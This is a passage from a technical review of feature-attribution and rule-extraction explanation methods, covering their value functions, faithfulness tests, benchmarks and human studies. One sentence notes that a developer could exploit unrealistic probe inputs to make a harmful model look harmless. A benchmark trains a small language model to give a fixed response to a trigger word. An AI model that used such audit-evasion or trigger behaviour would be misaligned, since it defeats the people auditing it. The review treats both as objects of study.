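Averaged over the two orders, the interventional attributions are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional attributions are 0.25 each, so x₂ gets half the credit although the model never uses it. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem, because the theorem's axioms apply to the value function, and the conditional value function depends on x₂.

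### The case for each

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional function on causal grounds. They distinguish a patient's true features from the numbers entered into the program. Two features may be inseparable in a patient, but anyone can change x₂ in the program and leave x₁ alone, and the output will stay the same. Explaining the program means explaining how its inputs cause its output, which doesn't require knowing how fevers and coughs cause each other.

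On this view, SHAP's inventors, Lundberg and Lee, derived the right calculation from the wrong definition of absence. They defined absence with the conditional function, which is hard to compute, and then approximated it by assuming that the features are independent. This approximation is the interventional function. Janzing and colleagues advise keeping it, and they criticise later attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional function more accurately.

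Sundararajan and Najmi worry that a fairness auditor who sees a large attribution for a protected feature will conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the model uses it. They trained a linear model to predict how diabetes progressed in 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional function gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

They also show that an input's conditional attribution can fall when raising that input increases the output. Suppose the output is 100x + y, and the data contain three equally common cases: x and y both 1, only x equal to 1, and only y equal to 1. If x is 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but y's attribution falls from about +16 to about −8. This happens because y is 0 only when x is 1 in these data, so knowing that y is 0 implies a high output, and the attribution credits y for that information about x.

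Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that people sometimes want this kind of credit. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success doesn't care which genes one model uses. If two genes rise and fall together, a model may use one and drop the other, though either could be the cause.

To test this, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from each correlated group, and ranked the genes by their average attribution. They found more of the 40 chosen genes with the conditional ranking than with the interventional one.

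However, another remedy worked about as well. Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and interventional attributions then recovered more true genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional attributions took six hours on a laptop. The experiment supports spreading credit among related genes, but it gives little reason to do so in the explanation if the model can do it.

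Tests from both sides also favour the interventional function. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They then set each applicant's features to the average, starting with the feature the explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. Janzing and colleagues trained linear models on smartphone sensor data and found that interventional attributions were closer to the correct ones.

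These results are close to true by definition. In a linear model, a feature's interventional attribution is exactly how much setting that feature to its average changes the output. Janzing and colleagues use the same quantity as their standard of correctness. The tests confirm that the interventional function measures the effect of changing one input at a time, but they can't show whether an explanation should measure that effect.

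The two groups sometimes draw opposite conclusions from the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The conditional function still gave body mass index some importance, because it is correlated with the features the model does use. Sundararajan and Najmi would call that misleading, but Chen and colleagues see it as a way to detect hidden bias, since a model that never receives a sensitive feature can still depend on it through correlated features. They admit that checking the correlations would also reveal such dependence.

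An auditor therefore can't tell from a conditional attribution for a protected feature whether the model uses that feature or only something correlated with it. The interventional function is better for explaining what a particular network does with its inputs, which Chen and colleagues agree is the goal in most applications. They reject the suggestion, which they trace to Kumar and colleagues, that having two value functions is a fatal problem for Shapley explanations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between them as controversial.

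### Inputs the network has never seen

A serious weakness of the interventional function is that it runs the model on mixtures of different people. In the diabetes data, it might combine a 21-year-old's age with a 45-year-old woman's ten pregnancies. Chen and colleagues report that critics call such cases "impossible data points". The network never trained on such cases, so its answers for them may be arbitrary, but they still count towards the attribution.

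The example with two equal inputs shows how much this can matter. Here are three models that agree on all the real data, where x₁ and x₂ are either both 0 or both 1:

| Model | Interventional: x₁ and x₂ | Conditional: x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₁ · x₂ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 1.5 and −1 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

No test on real cases could distinguish these models, and nothing in the data would lead training to produce one rather than another. The interventional attributions differ because they also depend on the outputs when one input is 1 and the other is 0. They describe each model correctly, but some of the behavior they describe may never affect a real person. The conditional attributions depend only on realistic cases, so they can't show that the third model subtracts x₂. That would matter if the two inputs began to differ, for example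 because a hospital changed how it recorded one of them.

LIME shares the interventional function's weakness of testing the model on unrealistic inputs. Its altered texts lack half of their distinct words on average, and its altered images contain a patchwork of grey that few photographs have. Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar point about using Shapley values with a black reference image, which produces pictures that mix black pixels with real ones. Integrated gradients changes all the pixels together, so it produces darker versions of the whole picture.

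DeepLIFT runs the network only on the case and the reference, so it never gives the network a mixture of the two. Its reference can still be unrealistic. For example, Shrikumar and colleagues used letter frequencies as a reference for DNA, and these do not form a sequence that could exist.

A dishonest developer can also exploit differences between real and artificial cases to make a harmful model look harmless when probed this way.

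The conditional function avoids unrealistic inputs in principle, but it is hard to estimate. The obvious method is to average over real cases that match the patient, but with precise measurements there may be no other matches. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every one of the patient's values is unique in the data, all features get the same attribution, whatever the model does. Whichever feature comes first leaves only the patient herself as a match, so that feature gets the whole difference between her prediction and the average, and later features get nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so their attributions are equal. A tiny amount of random noise in the measurements is enough to cause this.

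One remedy is to accept near matches, such as values within a tenth of a standard deviation. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this on the diabetes model and found that the attributions depended on how near a match had to be, with no clear way to choose that distance. Other researchers assume that the features follow a bell-shaped distribution, or train a second neural network to fill in the gaps. The explanation then depends on that assumption or that network as well as on the model.

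Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting a model's inputs as independent factors to avoid the dilemma. The two value functions would then agree, and combining values from different people would no longer create impossible cases. They leave this to future work. The factors would also have to mean something to the person reading the explanation.

### How RuleMatrix invents whole cases

RuleMatrix runs the network on shifted copies of real cases. It doesn't remove features, so it needs no reference or value function. An interventional mixture takes some values from one person and the rest from another, but each of RuleMatrix's artificial patients resembles one real patient in every respect, so our 21-year-old is unlikely to be given ten pregnancies.

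But RuleMatrix smooths each numeric feature separately, so a patient's weight can go up while her body mass index goes down. If two measurements had a correlation of 1, independent shifts of 0.55 standard deviations, as in the diabetes data, would lower it to 1 / (1 + 0.55²), or about 0.77. An interventional mixture that kept one measurement and replaced the other would lower it to 0. The shifts can also produce impossible values, such as a negative number of pregnancies.

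Unlike the attribution methods, RuleMatrix has a safeguard against unrealistic artificial data. Ming and colleagues train the rule list on artificial cases but measure its fidelity on real cases they had set aside. If the artificial cases were unrealistic enough to produce the wrong rules, fidelity on the real cases would fall. LIME measures its surrogate's fit on the same altered copies used to fit it, so that measure can't reveal whether the copies were unrealistic.

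### How people choose a reference

Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They used black as the reference for the digits and letter frequencies for DNA. They also got sensible results for DNA by shuffling the sequence several times, explaining the prediction against each shuffled version, and averaging the scores.

Genomics researchers have since adopted the shuffling method. In *ChromBPNet*, Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) use DeepLIFT on a network that predicts how accessible a stretch of DNA is to proteins. For each sequence, they generate 20 shuffled versions that keep the frequency of each pair of neighbouring letters, then average the scores over them.

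A shuffled sequence contains the same letters in a different order, so the scores reflect the arrangement of the letters, which is what a protein recognises when it binds. It is also a possible piece of DNA, unlike a sequence of fractional letters. A single shuffle would leave roughly a quarter of the positions with their original letter by chance, and those positions would score zero however important they were. With 20 shuffles, almost every position differs from the reference in at least some of them.

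Outside images and DNA, the natural reference is often less clear. Sarpong and Commey list all zeros, the population average, samples from the training data, a blurred copy of an image and a paraphrase of a sentence as common references. All zeros is convenient, and gradient × input uses it implicitly. It suits images with a black background, but in a table of medical measurements it represents a patient with no blood glucose and no blood pressure.

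In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues listed as an open question how to compute a good reference from the data. In *Deep Learning and Explainable AI*, a 2025 review of methods for genetics, Wang, Zuo and colleagues report that the choice of reference can strongly affect the accuracy of the attributions, and that researchers still have no agreed guideline for making it.

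## How faithful the explanations are to the model

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. An explanation can have perfect local accuracy, or imitate the model with almost perfect fidelity, and still be unfaithful. Faithfulness is harder to test than local accuracy or fidelity because nobody has a correct account of the model's computation to compare the explanation with.

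### Why adding up and agreeing are not enough

Local accuracy only requires the contributions to add up to the correct total. For the patient with a sickness score of 2, an explanation that gave the fever +100 and the cough −98 would meet this requirement just as well as SHAP's +1 for each. SHAP and DeepLIFT produce correct totals by design, so checking the total can only reveal a software fault.

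Fidelity measures how closely an explanation's answers match the model's, but not whether the explanation reflects how the model reached them. For example, the rule list that named cough medicine instead of the cough had perfect fidelity.

A surrogate can also agree closely with a network and miss what makes the network worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then fitted a weighted sum to the network's predictions. For comparison, he fitted another weighted sum directly to the true costs. The figures are R², where 1 is a perfect match:

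| Model | Match with the network | Match with the true costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | – | 0.87 |
| Weighted sum fitted to the true costs | – | 0.78 |
| Weighted sum fitted to the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The surrogate matched the network well but predicted costs worse than a simple model trained without the network. On the same data, this can only happen if the network's errors rise or fall steadily with some input, so that the surrogate reproduces them.

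In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices, leaving out the areas with the lowest and highest incomes. The surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network in the middle range but better than the network in the high-income areas. Its fidelity to the network did not reflect this reversal, because it was about 0.65 in both.

These experiments used regression, which predicts quantities, and their surrogates were weighted sums, so the results apply to rule lists only by analogy. But the same problem could occur in the diabetes study. Its networks were only slightly more accurate than always answering "healthy", so a list that matched one of them 91% of the time could still miss everything that made the network more accurate. The problem isn't inevitable, since TREPAN's trees predicted the true classes better than trees trained directly on the data. It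 matters more to someone who reads the rules to learn about diabetes than to someone who only wants to predict the network's answers.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

The most common test of faithfulness removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's output falls. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, write ten versions of this test in a common notation. Six use only the order of the features, and four compare the sizes of the attributions with the changes in output. Different versions often give conflicting results, and the sickness score is enough to produce a conflict:

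| Symptoms removed | Fall in the score | SHAP: sum of their attributions | LIME, very narrow kernel: sum of their weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fever | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Cough | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | −6 |

Which method does better depends on how many features the test removes at once. If the test removes one symptom at a time, LIME's weights are exactly right and SHAP's have the wrong sign. If it uses all four rows, the correlation with the fall in the score is 0.33 for SHAP and −0.33 for LIME.

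Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation is the best possible on all ten versions if it matches the effects of every set of removals as well as any explanation could. They assume that such an explanation exists, but none does for the sickness score, at least under their definitions, which use non-negative importance scores and the size of the change in output. Removing one symptom changes the sickness score by 3 and removing both changes it by 2, so the one symptom would need a higher importance than the two together, which is impossible when neither importance is negative.

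Deleting a feature also creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on, so the output may fall because the input is unusual rather than because the feature is missing. The test favours tools that use the same replacement for absent features as it does.

### Retraining without them

A test called Remove and Retrain deletes the top-ranked features from all the data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Retraining avoids testing a model on inputs unlike its training data.

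But the test then measures a different model. If two columns carry the same information and the original network uses only one, the new network can do just as well without that column, so a faithful explanation would fail. The test also takes a lot of computation, as *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) points out. The paper adds that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than a random ranking in the test's original trial, so the test failed to separate them even though guided backpropagation ignores later layers of the network and integrated gradients doesn't.

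### Randomising the weights

Another test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer, and checks whether the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same can't be describing what the network learned.

Sixt and colleagues ran this test on DeepLIFT and a range of other methods that use special rules to send credit backwards through a network. They used image networks and 200 pictures, and DeepLIFT was the only one of these methods that they describe as passing. Many of the others also produced almost the same explanation for a randomly chosen class as for the correct one.

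The failures have a mathematical cause. Many of these methods pass back only positive credit, so each layer multiplies the credit by a table of numbers that are never negative. Suppose a layer turns credits (p, q) into (2p + q, p + 2q), and that the explanation starts with all its credit on "cat" or all of it on "dog":

| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
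| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) |

After three layers, both explanations divide the credit almost equally. In a deep network the difference practically disappears, so the last layer, which decides between cat and dog, has almost no influence on the explanation. DeepLIFT avoids this because a negative weight can turn positive credit into negative credit and vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues stopped DeepLIFT from mixing positive and negative credit in this way, it failed as the other methods had.

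LIME and Kernel SHAP were not part of the experiment, but they can't have this particular fault because they use only the network's outputs.

Passing a randomization test is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. It rules out an explanation that ignores the model's weights, but an explanation can depend on every weight and still be wrong. Failing the test isn't conclusive either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) argues that methods can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, and notes that the original tests discarded the signs of the attributions.

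### Planting the right answer

Researchers can also create data in which they know which features matter, but a model trained on it may not use those features. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) describes a test with three informative features and seven redundant ones. When the redundant features contained little noise, the random forest relied on them more than on the informative ones. LIME's explanations matched the forest's own feature ranking much better than they matched the intended answer, so scoring them against the intended answer would have understated how faithful they were to the model.

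One way to know which features matter to a network is to build it by hand. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) did this in *XAI-Units*, using small networks that each show one kind of behaviour, such as two features that cancel. Another way is to measure each feature's importance on a trained network. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) used pictures of artificial birds made of parts such as a beak and wings. They removed one part at a time, measured how much the network's output changed, and treated the change as the part's true importance. The training pictures included birds with missing parts, so the removals didn't produce unfamiliar inputs.

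Even with full control of the network, a benchmark's designers have to define "importance". Under the one-part-at-a-time definition, the true importance of the fever is −3, so SHAP's +1 counts as an error. The benchmark therefore partly measures whether a tool uses the designers' definition.

### The tools head to head

The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 don't agree on a winner.

In their study of hospital records, Fan and colleagues explained about 1,000 cases for each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They multiplied two quantities to get each tool's score. One was the fall in the predicted probability after removing the features ranked as relevant, and the other was 1 minus the fall after removing those ranked as irrelevant. The table counts wins over the nine combinations of task and network:

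| Tool | Wins against LIME | Wins against DeepLIFT | Wins against SHAP | Wins against a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 7 | 6 | – | 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 5 | – | 3 | 6 |
| LIME | – | 4 | 2 | 6 |

SHAP was more reliable than LIME or DeepLIFT, although integrated gradients did better than SHAP in seven of the nine comparisons. LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than a random ranking three times. For DeepLIFT, all three were on networks with attention, a mechanism that multiplies signals together. LIME's poor result may be partly due to noise, because it used only 200 altered copies per case instead of the usual default of 5,000.

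LIME scored slightly higher than SHAP for faithfulness on two other tabular datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports faithfulness as a rank correlation, on which random attributions score about 0. On Californian house prices, LIME scored 0.71 and SHAP 0.63. On the wine quality data, which has 11 correlated chemical measurements, LIME scored 0.31 and SHAP 0.29.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that the order can reverse on the same pictures. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and gave each explanation two scores. The overlap score is 1 if the explanation distributes importance exactly as the true answer does. The ranking score measures how well the explanation separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, and guessing gets 0.5. They also turned the outlines into time series and tested a simple table with three features.

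| Data and measure | LIME | Kernel SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes, overlap | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Silhouettes, ranking | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Time series, overlap | 0.44 | 0.01 | Not tested |
| Table, overlap | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

LIME and Kernel SHAP did well on ranking because they worked with patches that separated the bird from the background, but the overlap scores show that they divided the importance badly among the bird's parts. On the time series, Kernel SHAP treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature. A variant of SHAP that works with windows of time scored 0.42, close to LIME's score.

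The plain gradient scored 0.98 on the table, far above all three tools. This is nearly true by definition, because the benchmark measured a feature's importance by lowering the feature's value by a hundredth of its range, and the gradient predicts the effect of such small changes. DeepLIFT instead explained the difference between the model's output for the given input and its output for an input of all zeros.

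Lee and colleagues' hand-built networks show which kinds of behaviour cause trouble. The figures are average squared errors, so lower is better:

| What the network computes | LIME | Kernel SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Features that cancel others | 0.179 | 0.470 | 0.175 |
| Features that change others' weights | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| Logical AND | 0.064 | 0.355 | 0.000 |

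All three tools explained the weighted sum correctly, but their results differed when features interacted. DeepLIFT did best overall here, though a version of LIME that uses the lasso had a lower error (0.092) on features that cancel each other. Most of Kernel SHAP's error on the logical AND came from estimation, since estimating Shapley values by adding features in random orders gave an error of only 0.010.

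The benchmark also revealed a fault in Captum, a widely used software package. One network had inputs that raised the scores of all classes equally and so couldn't affect the prediction, but Captum's version of DeepLIFT gave them a lot of credit, with an average error of 62.9. Captum subtracted each input's average contribution over the classes only when explaining probabilities, although DeepLIFT's inventors meant this correction for logits. Applying it to the logits reduced the error to zero.

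Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. In the version that responded most reliably, LIME put 37% of its attribution on the trigger word and Kernel SHAP put 14%. A simpler method, deleting each word in turn, put 100% on the trigger word.

The ranking of LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT is not consistent across these data sets and measures. Their settings also differ too much for a fair comparison. For example, Kernel SHAP used 25 samples on the silhouettes, while LIME used 1,500.

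### When the tools disagree

These differences can give users conflicting explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation tools. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one tool on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree. They counted explanations as disagreeing if the top features, their order or their signs differed, but not if only the numbers did, since LIME weights and Shapley values are on different scales.

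Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures and applied them to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. The results varied widely with the type of data:

- **Tables.** For a network trained on the COMPAS data, which have seven features, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German credit data, which have 20 features.
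- **Text.** On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
- **Images.** LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they used the same patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. For the model 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 10, the plain gradient ranks *a* first (3 against 1), while gradient × input ranks *b* first (10 against 3), and both rankings are correct. In the experiments, methods that measure similar things, such as gradient × input and integrated gradients, consistently agreed, which fits this explanation.

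Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that their explanations are faithful to the model. LIME and Kernel SHAP both switch off patches of an image and fit a weighted sum to the model's outputs, so they can make the same mistake.

In another study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite tool, or didn't know what to do. The benchmarks don't support favouring one tool for all purposes.

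### What an attribution can't guarantee

Many users want to know what would happen if a feature changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large class of methods, the attribution alone can't reliably answer this. The theorem has three conditions:

1. **The method.** Its attributions must add up for every model. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature must also get the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
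2. **The data.** The feature can take a continuous range of values around the case, and the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about.
3. **The models.** The set of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. According to the theorem, the user's worst-case chance of being right when the output rises and the worst-case chance when it falls can't add up to more than 1. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

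The idea of the proof fits in two models with a single feature:

f(x) = x

g(x) = min(3x, 2 − x)

The models f and g both output 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the case being explained, x = 1. Any method whose attributions sum to the difference between these outputs must therefore give x an attribution of +1 in both models. But raising x slightly from 1 raises f and lowers g. Conversely, changing a model only near the baseline can give x any attribution without changing the model's behaviour near the case.

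The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients. DeepLIFT isn't named in it, but DeepLIFT also fails on the two models above because its attributions add up too. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME, whose weights needn't add up, or to RuleMatrix, which doesn't produce attributions.

This result covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often trained networks mislead users. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They used each explanation method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain gradient did much better on some tabular datasets, as expected for questions about small changes. On images, every method performed close to random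 guessing.

A test on a language model supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP values for 116 of the model's internal features with the effects of changing those features. The size of a SHAP value weakly predicted the size of the effect, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two set-ups, but the value's sign did not predict the effect's direction.

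The theorem doesn't make SHAP values wrong as a division of credit. It also doesn't apply when the model is known to be simple, such as a weighted sum, where an attribution shows what a small change would do.

For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on changed inputs and checking the outputs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a better than 90% chance of detecting whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels, assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change. For the sickness score, one extra run is enough to find what the score would be without the fever.

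## Whether the explanations help people

An explanation can be faithful to the model without helping the person who reads it. A helpful explanation should let that person predict the model's answer on a new case, notice when the model is wrong, or make better decisions with it. A reader may gain one of these abilities without the others. For example, a nurse who could predict every sickness score exactly might still send home a patient whom the network had scored wrongly.

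The inventors' own tests only partly address whether the explanations help people. The husky and wolf study tested whether LIME helped students notice a fault. In the SHAP paper's human study, people divided up credit, which tests whether SHAP matches their intuitions, not whether it helps them.

Many studies measure whether people like an explanation rather than whether it helps them. In the sickness example, SHAP gives each symptom +1. A reader might well rate this explanation highly because it is short and its numbers add up, but it would mislead her if she used it to predict the score without the fever.

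People may also prefer having less to read. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), participants found LIME more helpful than SHAP and rated the experience of using it higher, at 3.60 on average. A group that saw no explanation gave the highest rating, 3.95, perhaps because their task was simpler.

### What the RuleMatrix study tested

Ming and colleagues tested RuleMatrix on nine people aged 22 to 30, six of whom were graduate students in computer science. The researchers don't describe any of the participants as working in the fields the tool was designed for, and they acknowledge that they have not fully validated it with experts.

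After a 15-minute tutorial and five minutes of free exploration, each participant answered 12 questions about a list of 20 rules that imitated a neural network trained on diabetes data. There were two questions of each type, so the nine participants gave 18 answers per type. They took 14 minutes and 43 seconds on average to answer all 12 questions.

| Task | Correct answers out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Pick the text that describes a given rule | 16 |
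| Pick the rule that appears in the list | 18 |
| Pick the rule that represents the network most reliably | 17 |
| Pick the rule that covers the most cases | 17 |
| Pick the rule where the network is most likely to be wrong | 17 |
| Predict the network's answer for a patient | 18 |
| Name the rule used for that prediction | 17 |

Most questions offered four choices, so guessing would have produced four or five correct answers out of 18. The two mistakes in the first row came from the written descriptions, where participants confused "29 < x" with "x < 29".

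The results show that people with a technical background can learn to read the display in about 20 minutes. The study didn't compare it with another tool, so a plain text list or LIME might have worked as well. The question about the network's errors also tested whether participants could read the display, because it marks known errors with stripes. A doctor seeing a new patient wouldn't have those marks. Predicting the network's answer is closer to real use, but two patients are too few to show how often a list with about 90% fidelity would mislead its reader.

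### Columns make rules faster to read

*Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, which compared four ways of displaying the same 18 rules. The researchers recruited 338 people online and analysed the answers of 303, each of whom saw only one display. The baseline was an ordinary text list. The other three displays put each feature in its own column, as RuleMatrix does, and showed the conditions as text, graphics or both.

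The two tasks were to work out the most common prediction for a person with certain features and to find what the rules for a given prediction had in common. Each question took about 40 seconds with the text list.

| Display in columns | Time saved, first task | Time saved, second task | Change in accuracy, first and second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 18 seconds | 7 seconds | +3 and 0 points |
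| Graphics | 19 seconds | 11 seconds | +2 and −2 points |
| Both | 19 seconds | 10 seconds | +2 and +1 points |

The columns saved far more time than the graphics did. Accuracy hardly changed, but on the first task it was already close to 100%, so the displays had little room to improve it. Yuan and colleagues also point out that they tested how well people read rules, not how well people understood the model the rules describe.

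The experiment supports RuleMatrix's use of columns, but it tested independent rules, while RuleMatrix's rules are ordered. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people interpreted independent rules faster and more accurately than ordered lists.

SuRE, the successor to RuleMatrix, arranges rules in a tree, and its test was closer to the RuleMatrix study. Yuan and colleagues asked 24 students with experience of machine learning to read the tree and search it for particular rules. On each of the ten questions, 22 to 24 of them answered correctly. Again, the study did not compare the tree with another display.

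In one study, researchers watched seven data practitioners at a bank use SuRE to explore a loan model for 90 to 120 minutes each. The practitioners almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at once, even when the rules had more. This may be a problem for ordered lists, where each rule also depends on the ones above it. The practitioners often wanted to change a threshold in a rule and see whether the prediction changed, which SuRE didn't allow.

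Practitioners who knew the subject mostly used SuRE to check their own hunches, while the others followed whatever stood out on the screen. Yuan and colleagues warn that testing such a system only on people without this knowledge could skew the results, and the same warning applies to the nine participants in the RuleMatrix study.

### Predicting the model with LIME and SHAP

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a neural network's answers. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and another classified film reviews as positive or negative.

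In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples with the network's answers and predicted its answers for new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the answers for the new cases again. In the other version, they saw a case and the network's answer, and predicted whether an edit to the case would change the answer. Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the network was wrong half the time and students couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer.

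The researchers compared LIME with several other methods, including Anchors, a later tool by LIME's inventors. Anchors explains a single prediction by giving a rule, and similar cases that meet the rule are very likely to get the same prediction. Another group of participants saw explanations from LIME, Anchors and two other methods together.

| | Census data | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 71% | 63% |
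| Change with LIME | +11 points | +1 point |
| Change with Anchors | +5 points | +2 points |
| Change with four explanations together | 0 points | +4 points |

Only LIME's gain on the census data was statistically significant, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. With ten combinations of method and data, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 13% of the time. No group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the gain may come from seeing the examples a second time. Most of it can't, because the groups given other explanations also saw the examples twice and improved less.

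One film review shows how an attribution and a rule can both fail to help people predict a network's answer after an edit. The network had classified the original review as positive. The edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The Anchors rule consisted of the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied and gave no guidance. LIME listed five words with tiny weights, including the three that the edit changed, which suggested that the answer would stay the same. The answer changed to negative, and only 7 of the 13 responses given with explanations were right.

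Students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students made better predictions with explanations they rated higher. LIME had the highest average rating for film reviews, where it raised students' accuracy by about one percentage point.

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) compared LIME with SHAP in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*. They showed LIME's explanations to 24 people and SHAP's to 22, all for a neural network that sorted Boston homes into three price classes. The participants had technical backgrounds, but most had never used such tools.

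SHAP's explanations were significantly harder to understand for homes near the boundary between two classes, where the network's predictions were less certain. Participants predicted the network's output about equally well with either tool. When Jalali and colleagues added explanations of the network's mistakes and of contrasting cases, participants' predictions improved with both tools and were better with LIME than with SHAP. These tasks came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Every participant saw explanations, so the study can't show whether either tool was better than none.

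Jalali and colleagues replaced the feature names with codes such as "F1" because people in a trial run had relied on their own ideas about features such as crime rates. Yuan, Nov and Bertini had the same problem with diabetes and renamed the features after minerals. Hiding the names helps isolate the effect of the explanation, but a doctor would see the real names and could use them to spot an absurd reason.

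### Making decisions with SHAP

Predicting a model's output is usually a step towards making a decision. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people recruited online to accept or reject eight loan applications, after eight practice applications. One group had no help, and another saw the model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four more groups also saw an explanation: SHAP values, a rule from Anchors, similar applicants, or counterfactuals, which are small changes that would have reversed the prediction.

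The model was wrong on three of the eight applications, so anyone who always followed it would get five right. Cau and Spano had expected SHAP to help people most, but it didn't raise accuracy compared with the other conditions. Counterfactuals improved accuracy, mainly because they led people to follow the model more often when it was right. However, people found them harder to understand than other explanations.

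People relied more on the model when it reported high confidence. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in these cases, because the model was right on two of its four high-confidence predictions and three of its four low-confidence ones. People saw the confidence figure alongside the explanations, so they had to divide their attention between the two.

Professionals may need more than SHAP values. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians accepted a computer's advice more readily when it came with SHAP values and a clinical explanation than when it came with SHAP values only or with no explanation. Average usability scores, out of 100, were 60 for the advice alone, 69 with SHAP values, and 73 with both.

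The 63 surgeons and physicians in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* had all prescribed blood products before, so they were much closer to the intended users than students are. But acceptance only measures whether doctors follow the advice, and a more persuasive explanation does harm if it leads them to follow wrong advice.

In a student thesis, Orlowska asked clinicians to judge whether COVID-19 patients should go home or stay in hospital. The clinicians saw SHAP values, a small decision tree fitted around the case, and a model designed to be readable. They followed the advice they were given 86% of the time, although it was correct for only half of the cases shown. This suggests they relied on it too much, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused this, since doctors may follow a prediction without an explanation just as readily.

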